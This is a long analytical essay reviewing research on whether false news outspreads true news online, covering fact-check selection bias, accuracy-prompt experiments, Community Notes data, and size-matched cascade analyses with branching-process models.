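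Altay is a critic of the slogan, but he and Pfänder registered their main analyses in advance, and the result is too consistent to depend much on their choices. The selection of headlines is a more serious concern. Most of the studies used falsehoods that fact-checkers had already picked out. Three articles took fresh headlines from news outlets and had both participants and fact-checkers or researchers rate them shortly afterward. Participants in these studies were worse at telling true from false, and they tended to believe too much rather than too little. Some of the measured skill may therefore be due to fairly obvious falsehoods. Pfänder and Altay also warn that asking people about accuracy makes them think about it more than they would while scrolling.

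### Judging a story and sharing it

The main reply to the critics is that people can recognize a falsehood and share it anyway. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, found that whether a headline was true strongly affected how accurate people thought it was, but had little effect on whether they said they would share it. Yet most participants said it was important to share only accurate news.

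People might share false stories because they don't care about accuracy, or because they care but don't think about it when they share. Researchers can separate these explanations by reminding people about accuracy. As *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* explains, a reminder should change the behavior of people who hadn't considered accuracy, but make little difference to those who know a story is false and want to share it anyway. A typical reminder asks participants to rate the accuracy of one neutral headline before they decide which others to share.

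*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) combines all 20 such experiments that their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. The table gives average willingness to share on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | False headlines | True headlines | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reminder | 0.341 | 0.396 | 0.055 |
| After a reminder | 0.309 | 0.404 | 0.095 |

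With the reminder, willingness to share false headlines fell by about 10%, and willingness to share true ones did not change significantly. This is good evidence that inattention plays some part. But people who got the reminder were still about three-quarters as willing to share false headlines as true ones, so inattention may not be the whole explanation. The first row also matters for the debate about the 2018 study, because even without a reminder, participants slightly preferred to share true headlines.

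Independent researchers found a smaller effect. Pennycook and colleagues had reported in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020) that a single reminder nearly tripled the difference between people's willingness to share true and false headlines. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden repeated the experiment with 701 people in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (2021) and found no significant effect. After they added 882 more, the effect was significant but small. People's preference for sharing true headlines was d = 0.14 with the reminder and d = 0.10 without it. The gap between judging and sharing can therefore be wide. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, people without the reminder were more willing to share a true headline than a false one only about 53% of the time, compared with 79% for accuracy ratings.

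In the Association for Psychological Science's *A 'Nudge' May Not Be Enough to Counter Fake News Online*, Roozenbeek speculated that accuracy reminders wear off or that partisanship weakens them. Pennycook and Rand found no significant decline from one headline to the next within their experiments, but the effect could still fade over days. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, a later collaboration between researchers who disagreed about the role of partisanship, covered 21 experiments and 27,828 people. Reminders made Republicans and conservatives more discerning in all 70 versions of the analysis, although partisanship affected the size of the benefit for some reminders. The reminders seem to have a real but modest effect.

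Nearly all of these results, including Fay and colleagues', concern what people say they would share. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by language models, criticizes studies that report an advantage for true messages on these grounds. In one exception, a field experiment, Pennycook and colleagues measured actual sharing after sending accuracy reminders to Twitter users who had been sharing low-quality news. The users then shared higher-quality news, so inattention affects real sharing too.

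Experiments also leave out much of what happens on social media, where an algorithm chooses many of the posts, friends can see what a person shares, and the same claim may appear repeatedly. Identity can matter a great deal, and PsyPost's *Troubling study shows politics can trump truth to a surprising degree* describes research by Michael Schwalbe and colleagues on how political agreement competes with truth when people believe, share and remember news. In *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, Vellani, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in two experiments with 260 people that participants were more willing to share statements they had seen once before, because those statements seemed more accurate. People could therefore become more willing to share a false claim that spreads early as they see it again. But this also means that people consider accuracy when they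 share, even if repetition can mislead them about it.

Behavior on real platforms doesn't consistently favor falsehood either. Grabmeier (2023) reports in *True stories can win out on social media, study finds* that Reddit posts linking to news that fact-checkers rated true got nearly twice as many upvotes as posts linking to false news. Upvoting differs from retweeting, but if people simply preferred falsehood, we would expect their votes to show it too.

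## Whether fact-checked stories can stand for all news

The 2018 study included a story only if it had been fact-checked and a reply on Twitter linked to the fact-check. Mantzarlis and Altay point out that most true news never meets both conditions. An unusual sample can still show correctly whether false claims outspread true ones, but it is misleading if fact-checkers favor widely shared posts more strongly among false claims than among true ones, or the other way round. This is selection bias, a distortion that arises when the cases in a study differ systematically from the cases they stand for.

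### How checking can create a gap

In an invented example, people post 1,000 false claims and 10,000 true ones, and 5% of each kind go viral, so falsehood has no real advantage. Fact-checkers look out for viral hoaxes, so they check 80% of the viral false claims and 10% of the other false ones. They check only 1% of true claims, viral or not, because few true claims look doubtful.

| | Posted | Fact-checked |
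| --- | --- | --- |
| Big false claims | 50 | 40 |
| Small false claims | 950 | 95 |
| Share of false claims that went big | 5% | 30% |
| Big true claims | 500 | 5 |
| Small true claims | 9,500 | 95 |
| Share of true claims that went big | 5% | 5% |

Anyone who studied only the fact-checked claims would conclude that false claims go big six times as often as true ones. The general rule is:

odds of being big in the sample = real odds × (a / b)

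Here a is the share of big claims that the fact-checkers select, and b is the share of small claims they select. For false claims, a / b is 8, so odds of 5 to 95 that a claim is big become 40 to 95 among the claims they check. For true claims, a / b is 1, so the odds don't change.

A preference for big claims therefore doesn't bias the comparison if it applies equally to true and false claims. If the fact-checkers took 8% of the big true claims and 1% of the small ones, 30% of the true claims in the sample would also be big, and the gap would disappear. If they still favored big true claims but took 10% of all false claims regardless of size, truth would appear to spread six times as well as falsehood.

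A small selection bias could produce one part of the 2018 result. The odds of getting at least one retweet were about 1.9 times as high for false cascades as for true ones. Even if no real gap existed, this one would appear if selection favored retweeted posts 1.9 times as strongly among false claims as among true ones. The much larger gap among giant cascades would require a much stronger bias.

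The requirement for a reply favors widely seen posts, since more people might answer them. Pilarski, Solovev and Pröllochs (2023), in *Community Notes vs. Snoping*, collected 45,368 tweets from 2021 and 2022 that had a reply linking to Snopes, PolitiFact or a third fact-checking site. These tweets averaged 1,265 retweets, far more than an ordinary tweet gets. The 2018 study reduced this effect by adding other tweets of the same story, most of which nobody had retweeted. But a story still needed at least one reply to be included, and a story with a huge cascade had more chances of getting one.

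It is harder to say whether the reply requirement favors large *false* posts in particular, but misleading posts do attract corrections. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.2 million comments on 1,841 misleading posts and found that these posts drew significantly more correcting comments than random posts did. The median misleading post got its first correcting comment within about six minutes.

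However, readers' eagerness to correct falsehoods could tilt the sample toward large true posts instead. Suppose one reader in 1,000 replies to a false post with a link to a fact-check, but only one in 10,000 does so for a true post. A false post with 100 readers then has about a 10% chance of getting at least one such link, and one with 10,000 readers is almost certain to. For true posts, the chances are 1% and 63%. Having 10,000 readers instead of 100 thus raises a false post's chance of entering the sample about tenfold, but a true post's more than sixtyfold. The direction of the bias therefore depends on details that nobody has measured, and the best way to learn about the bias is to choose the posts differently.

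### Rumors that no fact-checker had covered

*The spread of true and false news online* includes a second sample to address this problem. Vosoughi and colleagues ran a rumor detector over 3 million English-language tweets from 2016 and trained three undergraduates to investigate the rumors it found. The students, who worked without knowing of one another, searched the web and labeled each rumor true, false or mixed. They discarded any rumor that a fact-checking site had already investigated.

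The students labeled 13,240 cascades and agreed on 90% of them. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.88. Among the cascades they agreed on, the results were nearly identical to those in the main data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap between false and true cascades was 0.131 for size, compared with 0.134 in the main sample. It was 0.139 for both depth and maximum breadth, and 0.066 for structural virality. False rumors scored higher on all four measures, and still did when the researchers added the cascades on which only two of the three students agreed.

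The students' sample is a stronger answer than the critics tend to allow. It removes both hurdles, since its stories had no fact-checks for people to link to in replies. It is also evidence against the kind of bias in the invented example. If fact-checkers had taken 40 of the 50 big false claims, only 10 of the 865 unchecked false claims would be big, or about 1%. The figure for unchecked true claims is 5%, so truth would lead among unchecked claims. In the students' sample, however, falsehood led by about the same margin as before. The fact-checkers' choices are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, unless the rumor detector had a similar bias.

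The detector appears to be the one in *A Semi-automatic Method for Efficient Detection of Stories on Social Media* (Vosoughi and Roy, 2016). A user first enters a query about an event, such as "Boston AND Bombing". The software discards tweets that assert nothing, like "I hate reporters!", which removes more than half of the tweets about a typical event. It then compares the remaining tweets in pairs, links those that have the same meaning, and groups the linked tweets into clusters. A person then browses the clusters for stories. In a test with 25 undergraduates and 21 rumors from Snopes, those using the best version of the tool found 81% of the rumors in five minutes per event.

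A claim that many people post in similar words forms a big cluster, which is easier to notice than a claim posted by one person. The second sample therefore probably still leans toward popular stories, although there is no obvious reason why it should lean further for false ones. The larger limitation is that the students were looking for rumors, so they may well have passed over reports that nobody doubted, even though the software accepts reports from the media and the police as assertions. The tweets also all come from a single year, a US presidential election year.

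The check makes it hard to attribute the gap to professional fact-checkers or to the people who link to their work. It does not show that the finding holds for undisputed news, and it is weaker evidence about the giant cascades because they barely affect the K-S gap.

### When Twitter users choose the posts

In January 2021 Twitter began a pilot of Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes. Volunteers could label any tweet as misleading or not misleading and write a note explaining why. This produced a large set of judged tweets that did not depend on professional fact-checkers. In this set, tweets labeled misleading spread less than those labeled not misleading.

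Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, analyzed 15,256 tweets that volunteers had judged in fact-checking notes by the end of February 2022. The 14,384 misleading tweets averaged 1,478 retweets, and the 872 that were not misleading averaged 2,478. With controls for each author's followers, accounts followed, account age and verified status, and for the tweet's emotional tone, its month and the delay before the note, misleading tweets still got 36.62% fewer retweets. The notes can't have caused this difference, because almost nobody could see them. The pilot had about 3,250 contributors, while Twitter had 41.5 million daily users in the United States.

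Drolsbach and Pröllochs attribute the reversal partly to whose posts get checked. Users whose tweets were checked on Birdwatch had about 40 times as many followers, on average, as users in the 2018 data. Just over 49% of them had verified accounts, compared with 2% in the 2018 data. The volunteers were also more likely to judge a tweet not misleading if it came from a prominent person. Users whose tweets they judged misleading had 41% fewer followers than users whose tweets they judged not misleading.

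This helps to explain the difference in average retweets, but not the figure of 36.62%, which already accounts for followers and verification. Drolsbach and Pröllochs accept this and suspect that volunteers and professionals choose posts differently in other ways too. One possibility, the reverse of the invented example, is that volunteers flag misleading tweets however widely they spread, but defend true ones mainly when many people are arguing about them. Fewer than 6% of the tweets in the sample carried a "not misleading" verdict, so these were unusual cases. The wider spread of true tweets on Birdwatch may be no more typical of Twitter than the wider spread of false stories in the 2018 study, and Drolsbach and Pröllochs do not claim that their sample is more representative.

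Still, their data show a serious gap in the 2018 sample. Its largest true cascade had 1,649 users, fewer than the *average* number of retweets for a tweet that Birdwatch volunteers judged not misleading. Very successful true tweets were evidently common enough for volunteers to find hundreds within about a year, but the 2018 sample had none on that scale. Comparing the sample's biggest true and false cascades is therefore a much less convincing way to describe Twitter as a whole.

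The labels are a weak point in the Birdwatch study. Each came from a single volunteer, the first to write a note on that tweet. When Drolsbach and Pröllochs showed 300 of the tweets and their notes to seven people, the group's median rating was at least partial agreement with the label for 73% of them. "Misleading" is also a broader category than "false". Volunteers could select several reasons for calling a tweet misleading, and they chose missing context (61% of those tweets) almost as often as factual error (62%).

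How far a falsehood spreads also varies with its type. Misleading tweets with factual errors or missing context got fewer retweets than tweets that were not misleading, but manipulated images and satire, which were both rare on Birdwatch, got more. If hoaxes and doctored photos are more common among the claims that Snopes investigates, the two studies may disagree partly because they looked at different kinds of falsehood. In *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023), the misleading tweets that spread furthest tended to be easy to believe and not especially harmful. Fact-checkers who concentrate on dangerous claims would therefore miss many of the most viral falsehoods, which would make falsehood seem to spread less than it does.

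Pilarski and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing posts by collecting tweets that drew a link to a fact-check and, from the same period, 18,805 tweets with Birdwatch notes. Only 581 tweets, or 0.9% of the total, were in both sets. The tweets with notes averaged 4,816 retweets, nearly four times as many as those with fact-check links. More than half of the tweets with fact-check links were replies, compared with 14% of those with notes. But when Birdwatch volunteers and professional fact-checkers had judged the same tweet, their verdicts agreed 80% of the time. Pilarski and colleagues conclude that findings based on fact-check links may not generalize.

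True posts also outspread misleading ones in later data, though less clearly. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) covers 30,267 tweets from July 2021 to April 2023. It compares 3,387 misleading tweets whose notes other volunteers had rated helpful with 5,602 tweets that volunteers had judged not misleading. The misleading tweets got fewer retweets and likes.

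The researchers then matched the two groups on the tweets' content and on the characteristics of the accounts that posted them, including followers and verified status. From July to early October 2022, before the public could see the notes, misleading tweets got an estimated 25% fewer retweets than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Over the next two months, when users in the United States could see notes, misleading tweets got 33% fewer, a significant difference. Visible notes could have caused some of the later gap, although Chuai and colleagues found no evidence that the public launch reduced the spread of misleading tweets relative to the others. The comparison from before the launch is cleaner, but it is only suggestive evidence that misleading tweets spread less.

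The choice of which misleading tweets to count made an even bigger difference. Tweets with notes rated helpful got about three times as many retweets before the launch as comparable tweets whose "misleading" notes had not earned that rating. Some of the latter may not have been misleading. Others may have had too few readers for their notes to collect enough ratings, in which case the rating system selects for popular posts.

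Pröllochs co-authored all these Birdwatch studies, so they are not fully independent of one another. But *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* found a similar pattern in a different kind of sample, Twitter conversations about rumors. Tweets that supported a rumor before anyone had confirmed or refuted it got more retweets when the rumor later proved true than when it proved false.

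### Ambiguity and falsehood

Fact-checkers often find that a claim is neither plainly true nor plainly false. If people keep returning to a story because they can't tell whether to believe it, researchers who compare true and false claims could mistake the effect of uncertainty for an effect of falsehood.

Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, tried to separate the two. They gathered about 1.9 million tweets on 123 stories that Snopes or PolitiFact had checked, of which 92 were on the false side, 22 were on the true side and 9 were mixed. They measured how often each story came back, rather than cascade size. A day counted as a peak if it had more tweets about the story than any day in the week before or after, and at least 10% as many as the story's busiest day. About half the stories had a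 single peak, and one had 31.

An earlier study of 17 rumors about the 2012 US election had found a dramatic difference, with 11 of 13 false rumors returning and none of the 4 true ones. To test this on more stories, Kauk and colleagues gave each story a rating x, from −2 for false through 0 for mixed to +2 for true, and fitted this model:

log μ = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

Here μ determines the expected number of peaks. If falsehood brings stories back, β₁ should be negative, and the number of peaks should fall steadily from false stories to true ones. If ambiguity brings them back, β₂ should be negative, and stories in the middle of the scale should have the most peaks.

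The falsehood-only model did no better than one that ignored the ratings. The ambiguity-only model was 6.6 times as likely as the falsehood-only model, on a standard measure of fit. The full model did best, with β₁ at −0.31 and β₂ at −0.36. Its curve peaks at a rating of about −0.4, between "mixed" and "mostly false". The ambiguity effect held up across the further checks, but the falsehood effect was unstable. For example, it was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for features of the tweets and their authors, such as negative language and follower counts. Even the best model explained less than 7% of the variation between stories, so most of what brings a story back has little to do with its rating.

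The 2018 study grouped "mostly false" claims with false ones, while Kauk and colleagues count them as ambiguous, so some of what the earlier study attributes to falsehood could belong to claims that are partly true. The 2018 counts are consistent with people posting a story afresh more often when it is ambiguous, since mixed stories had about 50% more cascades each than true or false ones. But ambiguity does not explain the sizes of those cascades, because mixed cascades were much smaller on average than false ones.

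Kauk and colleagues also used fact-checked stories, and included only those with at least 3,000 tweets. Their results are better evidence about how prominent disputed stories differ from each other than about news in general.

### A sample that would settle the question

To find out whether false posts spread further than true ones in general, researchers would need to pick posts at random and then check them. That way, a post's chance of being picked would not depend on whether it is true or whether anyone has questioned it.

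Checking a simple random sample of posts would be impractical, because only about one Twitter cascade in 100,000 in Goel and colleagues' data reached 1,000 users. If 2% of posts were false and spread no better than true ones, researchers would have to check about 500 million posts to find 100 false ones that reached that many users. False cases can also be scarce in a sample that starts from events rather than fact-checks. Kauk and colleagues note that CREDBANK, a dataset of Twitter events, had only one event that raters judged inaccurate.

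Researchers could solve the problem of size by sampling large and small cascades separately. Suppose they took 2,000 posts at random from those with more than 1,000 reposts and 2,000 from the rest. Fact-checkers would judge all 4,000 without seeing how far each had spread. If 4% of the large cascades and 2% of the small ones were false, the odds of a cascade growing large would be about twice as high for false posts as for true ones. If the percentages were equal, false posts would be as likely as true ones to pass 1,000 reposts.

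A project of roughly this scale already exists. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) randomly sampled 500 posts from each of six platforms in each country studied, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. A junior fact-checker labeled all 3,000 posts in each language, and a senior colleague independently labeled 600 of them. The study aimed to estimate how common misinformation is, and weighting by views suits that aim because the sample reflects what people see. To compare how far true and false posts spread, researchers would have to undo the weighting, and they would need enough little-seen posts to do so reliably.

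Some posts in that project had disappeared by the time the fact-checkers reached them. If platforms delete viral falsehoods faster than other posts, checking late would make falsehoods seem to spread less than they did. Researchers should therefore save each post when they sample it. They should also decide beforehand which posts make a factual claim, so that wedding and football photos don't count as true news.

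## Whether false stories spread in a different way or are only shared more

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that falsehood travelled farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than the truth. This might mean that false stories spread in a distinctive way, which a platform could learn to recognize, or only that people repost them more often. More reposting makes cascades bigger, and bigger cascades tend to be deeper and broader and to reach any given size sooner, so it could account for all four differences.

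### Matching cascades by size

Part of the link between size and shape is simple arithmetic. No step of a cascade can have more users than the maximum breadth, so:

size ≤ 1 + depth × maximum breadth

A cascade of 1,001 users must have a depth and a maximum breadth that multiply to at least 1,000, such as 10 steps with 100 users at each. A cascade of five users can't exceed 4 on either measure. If one group contains more big cascades, its cascades will usually be deeper and broader on average, even if people pass everything on in the same way.

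Suppose that 10% of small cascades and 50% of big ones go deeper than three steps, whether the story is true or false. If half of the false cascades are big but only a tenth of the true ones are, then 30% of false cascades and 14% of true ones will go deeper than three steps. False stories would therefore spread deeper overall, even though true and false cascades don't differ within each size group.

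Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the 2018 data from Vosoughi and colleagues. They paired each true cascade with a random false cascade of the same size and left out any cascade without a partner, according to Orozco Camacho's slides about the paper. They then compared depth, maximum breadth, structural virality and the time taken to reach a given number of users. They got the same results as Vosoughi and colleagues without matching, but the differences between true and false cascades almost disappeared when they matched cascades by size.

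Size matching seems able to detect differences in shape even though it discards a lot of data, in this case at least 58,000 of the 82,605 false cascades. Juul and Ugander also applied it to a dataset from Goel and colleagues, who had compared Twitter cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions and found that petitions spread more deeply and had higher structural virality. The differences between these four kinds of content persisted among cascades of equal size.

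The result for true and false news still rests on far fewer informative cases than the full sample. About three-quarters of the true cascades were single posts that nobody shared, so they have no shape to compare. Only about 6,100 had any reposts, and those with just one repost can have only one shape. The largest true cascade had 1,649 users, so there were no true cascades to match with the false ones above that size, and matching can't show whether those had an unusual shape.

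The cascade shapes also come from inferred trees. Errors that affect true and false stories alike could make a real difference between them harder to detect, though they evidently did not hide the difference between petitions and other content. Researchers who matched cascades by size on Facebook got a different result, so the Twitter finding may not apply to other platforms.

### Why more sharing need not change the shape

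Juul and Ugander also asked when two sets of cascades should differ in size but not in shape. This is simplest to see in a branching process, a model in which each post produces a random number of reposts and each repost produces more in the same way. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* gives a reason for treating reposts this way. People may need to hear a belief from several friends before adopting it, but the paper's model of Twitter assumes that seeing a post from one account is enough for someone to repost it.

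Let R be the sharing rate, the average number of further reposts that each post or repost produces. The original post produces R reposts on average, those produce R² between them, and the next step adds R³. If R is below 1, the expected size of the whole cascade is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If R rises by 70%, from 0.4 to 0.68, the expected size goes from 1.67 to 3.13, which is nearly double. The effect on large cascades is much greater. If the number of reposts per post follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, the probability that a cascade has exactly n users is e^(−Rn) (Rn)^(n−1) / n!. This gives the following results:

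| | R = 0.4 | R = 0.68 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected size | 1.67 | 3.13 |
| Chance of no reposts | 67% | 51% |
| Chance of more than 10 users | 0.24% | 5.3% |
| Chance of more than 50 users | about 1 in a billion | about 1 in 1,500 |

A cascade becomes large only if people keep resharing it, so the effect of a higher sharing rate compounds with each round of sharing. A moderate difference in how readily people share two kinds of story can therefore produce a huge difference in how often each kind appears among the biggest cascades.

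The shapes are another matter. A cascade of three users is either a broadcast, with two reposts from the author, or a chain. Under the Poisson model, the probabilities are:

broadcast: (e^(−R) R² / 2) × e^(−R) × e^(−R) = ½ R² e^(−3R)

chain: (e^(−R) R) × (e^(−R) R) × e^(−R) = R² e^(−3R)

The chain is twice as likely as the broadcast whatever R is. Raising R changes how often cascades reach three users, but one-third of those that do will still be broadcasts. The same reasoning works for larger cascades. If the n users in a cascade produce k₁, k₂, … kₙ reposts, the probability of that tree is:

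e^(−nR) R^(n−1) / (k₁! × k₂! × … × kₙ!)

R appears only in the first part, which is the same for every tree with n users, so the relative chances of different trees of that size depend only on the second part. Depth, breadth, structural virality and any other measure of shape therefore have the same distribution among cascades of equal size, whatever the value of R.

A different sharing rule would change the shapes of cascades. Suppose each person keeps passing a post on until they lose interest, with the same chance of stopping after each share. The number of reposts then follows a geometric distribution instead of a Poisson one, and half of all three-user cascades are broadcasts. In *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul, Strogatz and Ugander compared these two models in simulations with 30,000 cascades per dataset. Matching by size removed the differences in shape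 when two sets of cascades came from the same model with different sharing rates, but not when they came from different models.

This plausibly explains both of Juul and Ugander's results. Petitions may spread differently from videos, for example more from friend to friend and less from celebrities to their followers. True and false news seem to spread in much the same way, with people sharing the false stories more. But Juul and Ugander rightly say only that their findings are "consistent with" similar mechanisms, because people could share false stories out of outrage and true ones out of interest and still produce similar trees.

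The model is also much simpler than Twitter, where some accounts have no followers and others have over 100 million. *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes* notes that a few accounts often drive large-scale spread, and that cascades of similar size can have very different shapes. When audiences vary this much, a change in people's willingness to share can somewhat alter the mix of shapes. The mathematics therefore does not guarantee the close match that Juul and Ugander found between true and false cascades.

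### The mistaken report of 2022

False cascades in the 2018 data were still larger than true ones, and Juul and Ugander's explanation for the other differences depends on this difference in size. Many people nevertheless took their paper as a refutation of the 2018 study.

The best-known mistake appeared in *Science*, which had published the original 2018 study. In a March 2022 feature, *Studying—and fighting—misinformation should be a top scientific priority, biologist argues*, the journalist Kai Kupferschmidt reported that the study had failed to account for a bias in its choice of stories, and that the difference in "speed and reach" between false and true news disappeared when other researchers controlled for this bias.

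This was wrong in two ways. Juul and Ugander controlled for the size of cascades, which does not correct for how fact-checkers and Twitter users select stories. And the difference in reach disappeared because they had deliberately matched true and false cascades by size, so its disappearance is not evidence that true and false stories reach equally many people.

Daniel Engber, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, saw the passage and tweeted on March 24 that the famous study "was wrong" but that the reanalysis had received much less coverage. Hundreds of people retweeted him, some of them remarking on the irony. Within hours Kupferschmidt said he had made a mistake, and *Science* issued a correction the same day. In *I Shared Fake News About a Fake-News Study*, Engber (2022) apologized and explained what the reanalysis had really found. He noticed that people shared his false tweet another 28 times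 while he was talking to Juul. Juul said that other scientists had made the same mistake, and that he had to correct it almost every time he presented the work.

One tweet is poor evidence about whether falsehood outspreads truth. Engber was also struck that the reanalysis had only six citations in research papers while the original had about 5,000, but the reanalysis was then about four months old and the original had been out for four years.

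If false stories spread in a distinctive pattern, detection software could look for it, but if they are only shared more, the software has much less to go on. *Does False News Travel Faster?*, Lapointe's fact-check of the episode, therefore understates the disagreement between the two teams by calling it largely a matter of semantics, on the grounds that both agree false news reached more people. The confusion has continued in *Tracking evolving communities in fake news cascades using temporal graphs*, a 2026 paper about detecting fake news, which cites Juul and Ugander as showing that cascades of similar size can differ substantially in structure. They showed this for videos, pictures, news and petitions, but found almost the opposite for true and false news.

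### A closer look at single retweets

Measures of a whole cascade could miss differences in what happens inside it. In *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022) therefore examined the same 126,301 cascades one retweet at a time. They wanted to know whether people get better at stopping a false rumor as more people share it, or whether they follow the crowd. Their main analysis covers 3,724,197 posts and retweets of true and false stories. For each one, they counted its direct reposts and measured the time between it and the post it copied.

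In the 2018 data, each post or retweet of a false story produced an average of 0.977 further reposts, compared with 0.879 for a true story. These sharing rates don't depend on how researchers infer the trees. A cascade of n users always contains n − 1 reposts, so the average depends only on the number of cascades and the number of users. The rates are equivalent to average cascade sizes of about 43 users for false stories and about 8 for true ones.

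Pröllochs and Feuerriegel also report that 18.6% of the false posts and retweets were reposted at least once, compared with 13.7% of the true ones. Before any controls, false ones were therefore about 36% more likely to be passed on, much less than the widely cited 70%.

Their main results come from a regression of how sharing changes as a cascade grows deeper and older. It controlled for each user's followers, activity, account age and verified status, and for unexplained differences between cascades. Reposts became less common further from the original post, but the decline was smaller for false stories. An increase of one standard deviation in depth was associated with 27% fewer reposts for true stories and 12% fewer for false ones. Interest in false stories faded faster with time, however. An increase of one standard deviation in a cascade's age was associated with 4% fewer reposts for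 true stories and 8% fewer for false ones.

Pröllochs and Feuerriegel interpret the depth result as herd behavior. Users far from the source could have recognized and stopped the false rumors, but instead they seem to have followed those who had already shared them. The researchers acknowledge that depth does not measure herding directly, so the data can't establish this motive. A false story that reaches a distant community might spread there because it suits that community's politics, even if nobody cares how many others have shared it.

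Their timing results don't support the idea that individual users pass falsehoods on more quickly. The median delay between a post and a repost of it was about four and a half hours for false stories and 46 minutes for true ones. With controls, the delay was 12% longer for false stories. Vosoughi and colleagues had found that false stories reach a given number of users sooner, but that measure favors stories that many people share. A false story can reach 1,500 users quickly and then keep being reposted for weeks, which lengthens its average delay.

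The depth result seems to conflict with Juul and Ugander's. If false stories keep attracting more reposts far from the source, false cascades should be deeper than true cascades of the same size. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel addressed this by adding cascade-size fixed effects, which give each size of cascade its own baseline number of reposts. The estimate for how falsehood changes the effect of depth fell only from 0.191 to 0.190. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel see no contradiction, because they studied single retweets while Juul and Ugander studied whole cascades.

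Still, this check is weaker than size matching. It lets the baseline vary with size but assumes that sharing declines with depth in the same way in small and large cascades. If it doesn't, a difference due to size can appear in the regression as a difference between false and true stories, since all the largest cascades were false. The check also can't show that false posts get more reposts overall at a given size, because every cascade of n users has exactly n − 1 reposts. Any remaining difference has to come from where in the cascade or when the reposts occur, or from how many followers the users have.

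The two papers can both be right if the depth effect occurs only in the giant cascades, or if it is too subtle to show up in the overall shape. Juul and Ugander's is the more direct test of whether true and false cascades of equal size look different.

### Detecting falsehood and slowing it down

Pröllochs and Feuerriegel suggest that platforms could use the age and depth of a cascade to spot likely falsehoods early and send them to fact-checkers first. Juul and Ugander's result gives reason to doubt that this would work well. Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* says that if a true story and a false one have each reached 100 people, the pattern of sharing can't show which is which. According to Engber, some researchers had already tried and failed to build automated fact-checkers based on the 2018 findings.

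A cascade's size is only weak evidence of whether it is false. About 77% of the true and false cascades in the 2018 data were false, compared with 84% of those with at least one retweet, so learning that somebody had shared a claim would hardly change a fact-checker's opinion of it. Above 1,649 users, every cascade that was not mixed was false, but only because of how the stories entered the sample. Software trained on these data could learn to label every very popular post as false, and it would then be wrong about the many accurate tweets that spread to far more users than that.

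If false stories differ mainly in how readily people share them, the obvious remedy is to make people less ready to share them. Ugander argues that two other policies, limiting the reach of accounts with huge followings and warning users about stories that have passed through long chains of sharing, would slow true and false news equally. He compares the first to closing concerts and sporting events during an epidemic. He prefers measures more like a mask mandate, such as reminders to think about accuracy, which reduce the sharing of false news in particular. Stanford Engineering reports that he also suggests teaching people to recognize dubious sources, since sharing an idea, unlike catching a virus, involves a conscious decision.

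In the simple branching model, cutting the false sharing rate by 10%, from 0.977 to 0.879, would reduce the average false cascade from about 43 users to 8. Pennycook and Rand's reminders reduced people's stated willingness to share false headlines by about 10%. But the model probably overstates the benefit, because it also implies that the average user in a false cascade is more than 40 steps from the original post, while the average in Pröllochs and Feuerriegel's data is 1.78. Real cascades depend much more on a few accounts with large audiences than the model assumes, and much less on long chains in which small reductions could build up.

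A better estimate starts from the cascades that occurred. If each repost of a false story had a 10% chance of not happening, a user at depth d would remain in the cascade with probability 0.9ᵈ, because all d reposts leading to that user would have to happen. With the depths in the 2018 data, false cascades would lose about 16% of their users. True stories, whose average depth was 1.28, would lose about 12% if their reposts were cut at the same rate, so Ugander is nearly right that indiscriminate measures affect both alike. These figures ignore ranking algorithms, which might reduce a post's audience further once it gets fewer reposts.

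Shallow cascades also make large accounts more important than the comparison with concerts suggests. Limiting all large accounts would suppress a great deal of accurate news, but a platform can restrict just those that fact-checkers have repeatedly caught posting falsehoods, as Facebook did with its strikes policy. To do this, the platform needs evidence about what those accounts have posted, which it can't get from the shape of their cascades.

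## Whether the result holds on other platforms

On Facebook, false posts grew more slowly than other posts and got fewer reshares on average. They also travelled through longer chains than other posts of the same size. Juul and Ugander did not find that difference between true and false stories on Twitter. González-Bailón and colleagues got the Facebook results from records that outside researchers have never had for Twitter. But Facebook was trying to limit the spread of false posts at the time, so the records don't show what people would have shared without those restrictions.

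### What the Facebook records contain

For privacy reasons, the researchers could examine individual cascades only for the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares. These were 1.2% of the study's roughly one billion posts from 2020 and early 2021, but they received 54.5% of the views.

Fact-checkers working with Meta had rated about 114,000 of these large posts false, about 89,000 misleading in some other way (such as missing context), and only about 2,000 true. González-Bailón and colleagues therefore compared the false posts mainly with all large posts and with large political posts. This avoids the 2018 study's reliance on true claims that somebody had doubted. However, the group of all large posts includes falsehoods that no fact-checker noticed and many posts that aren't news.

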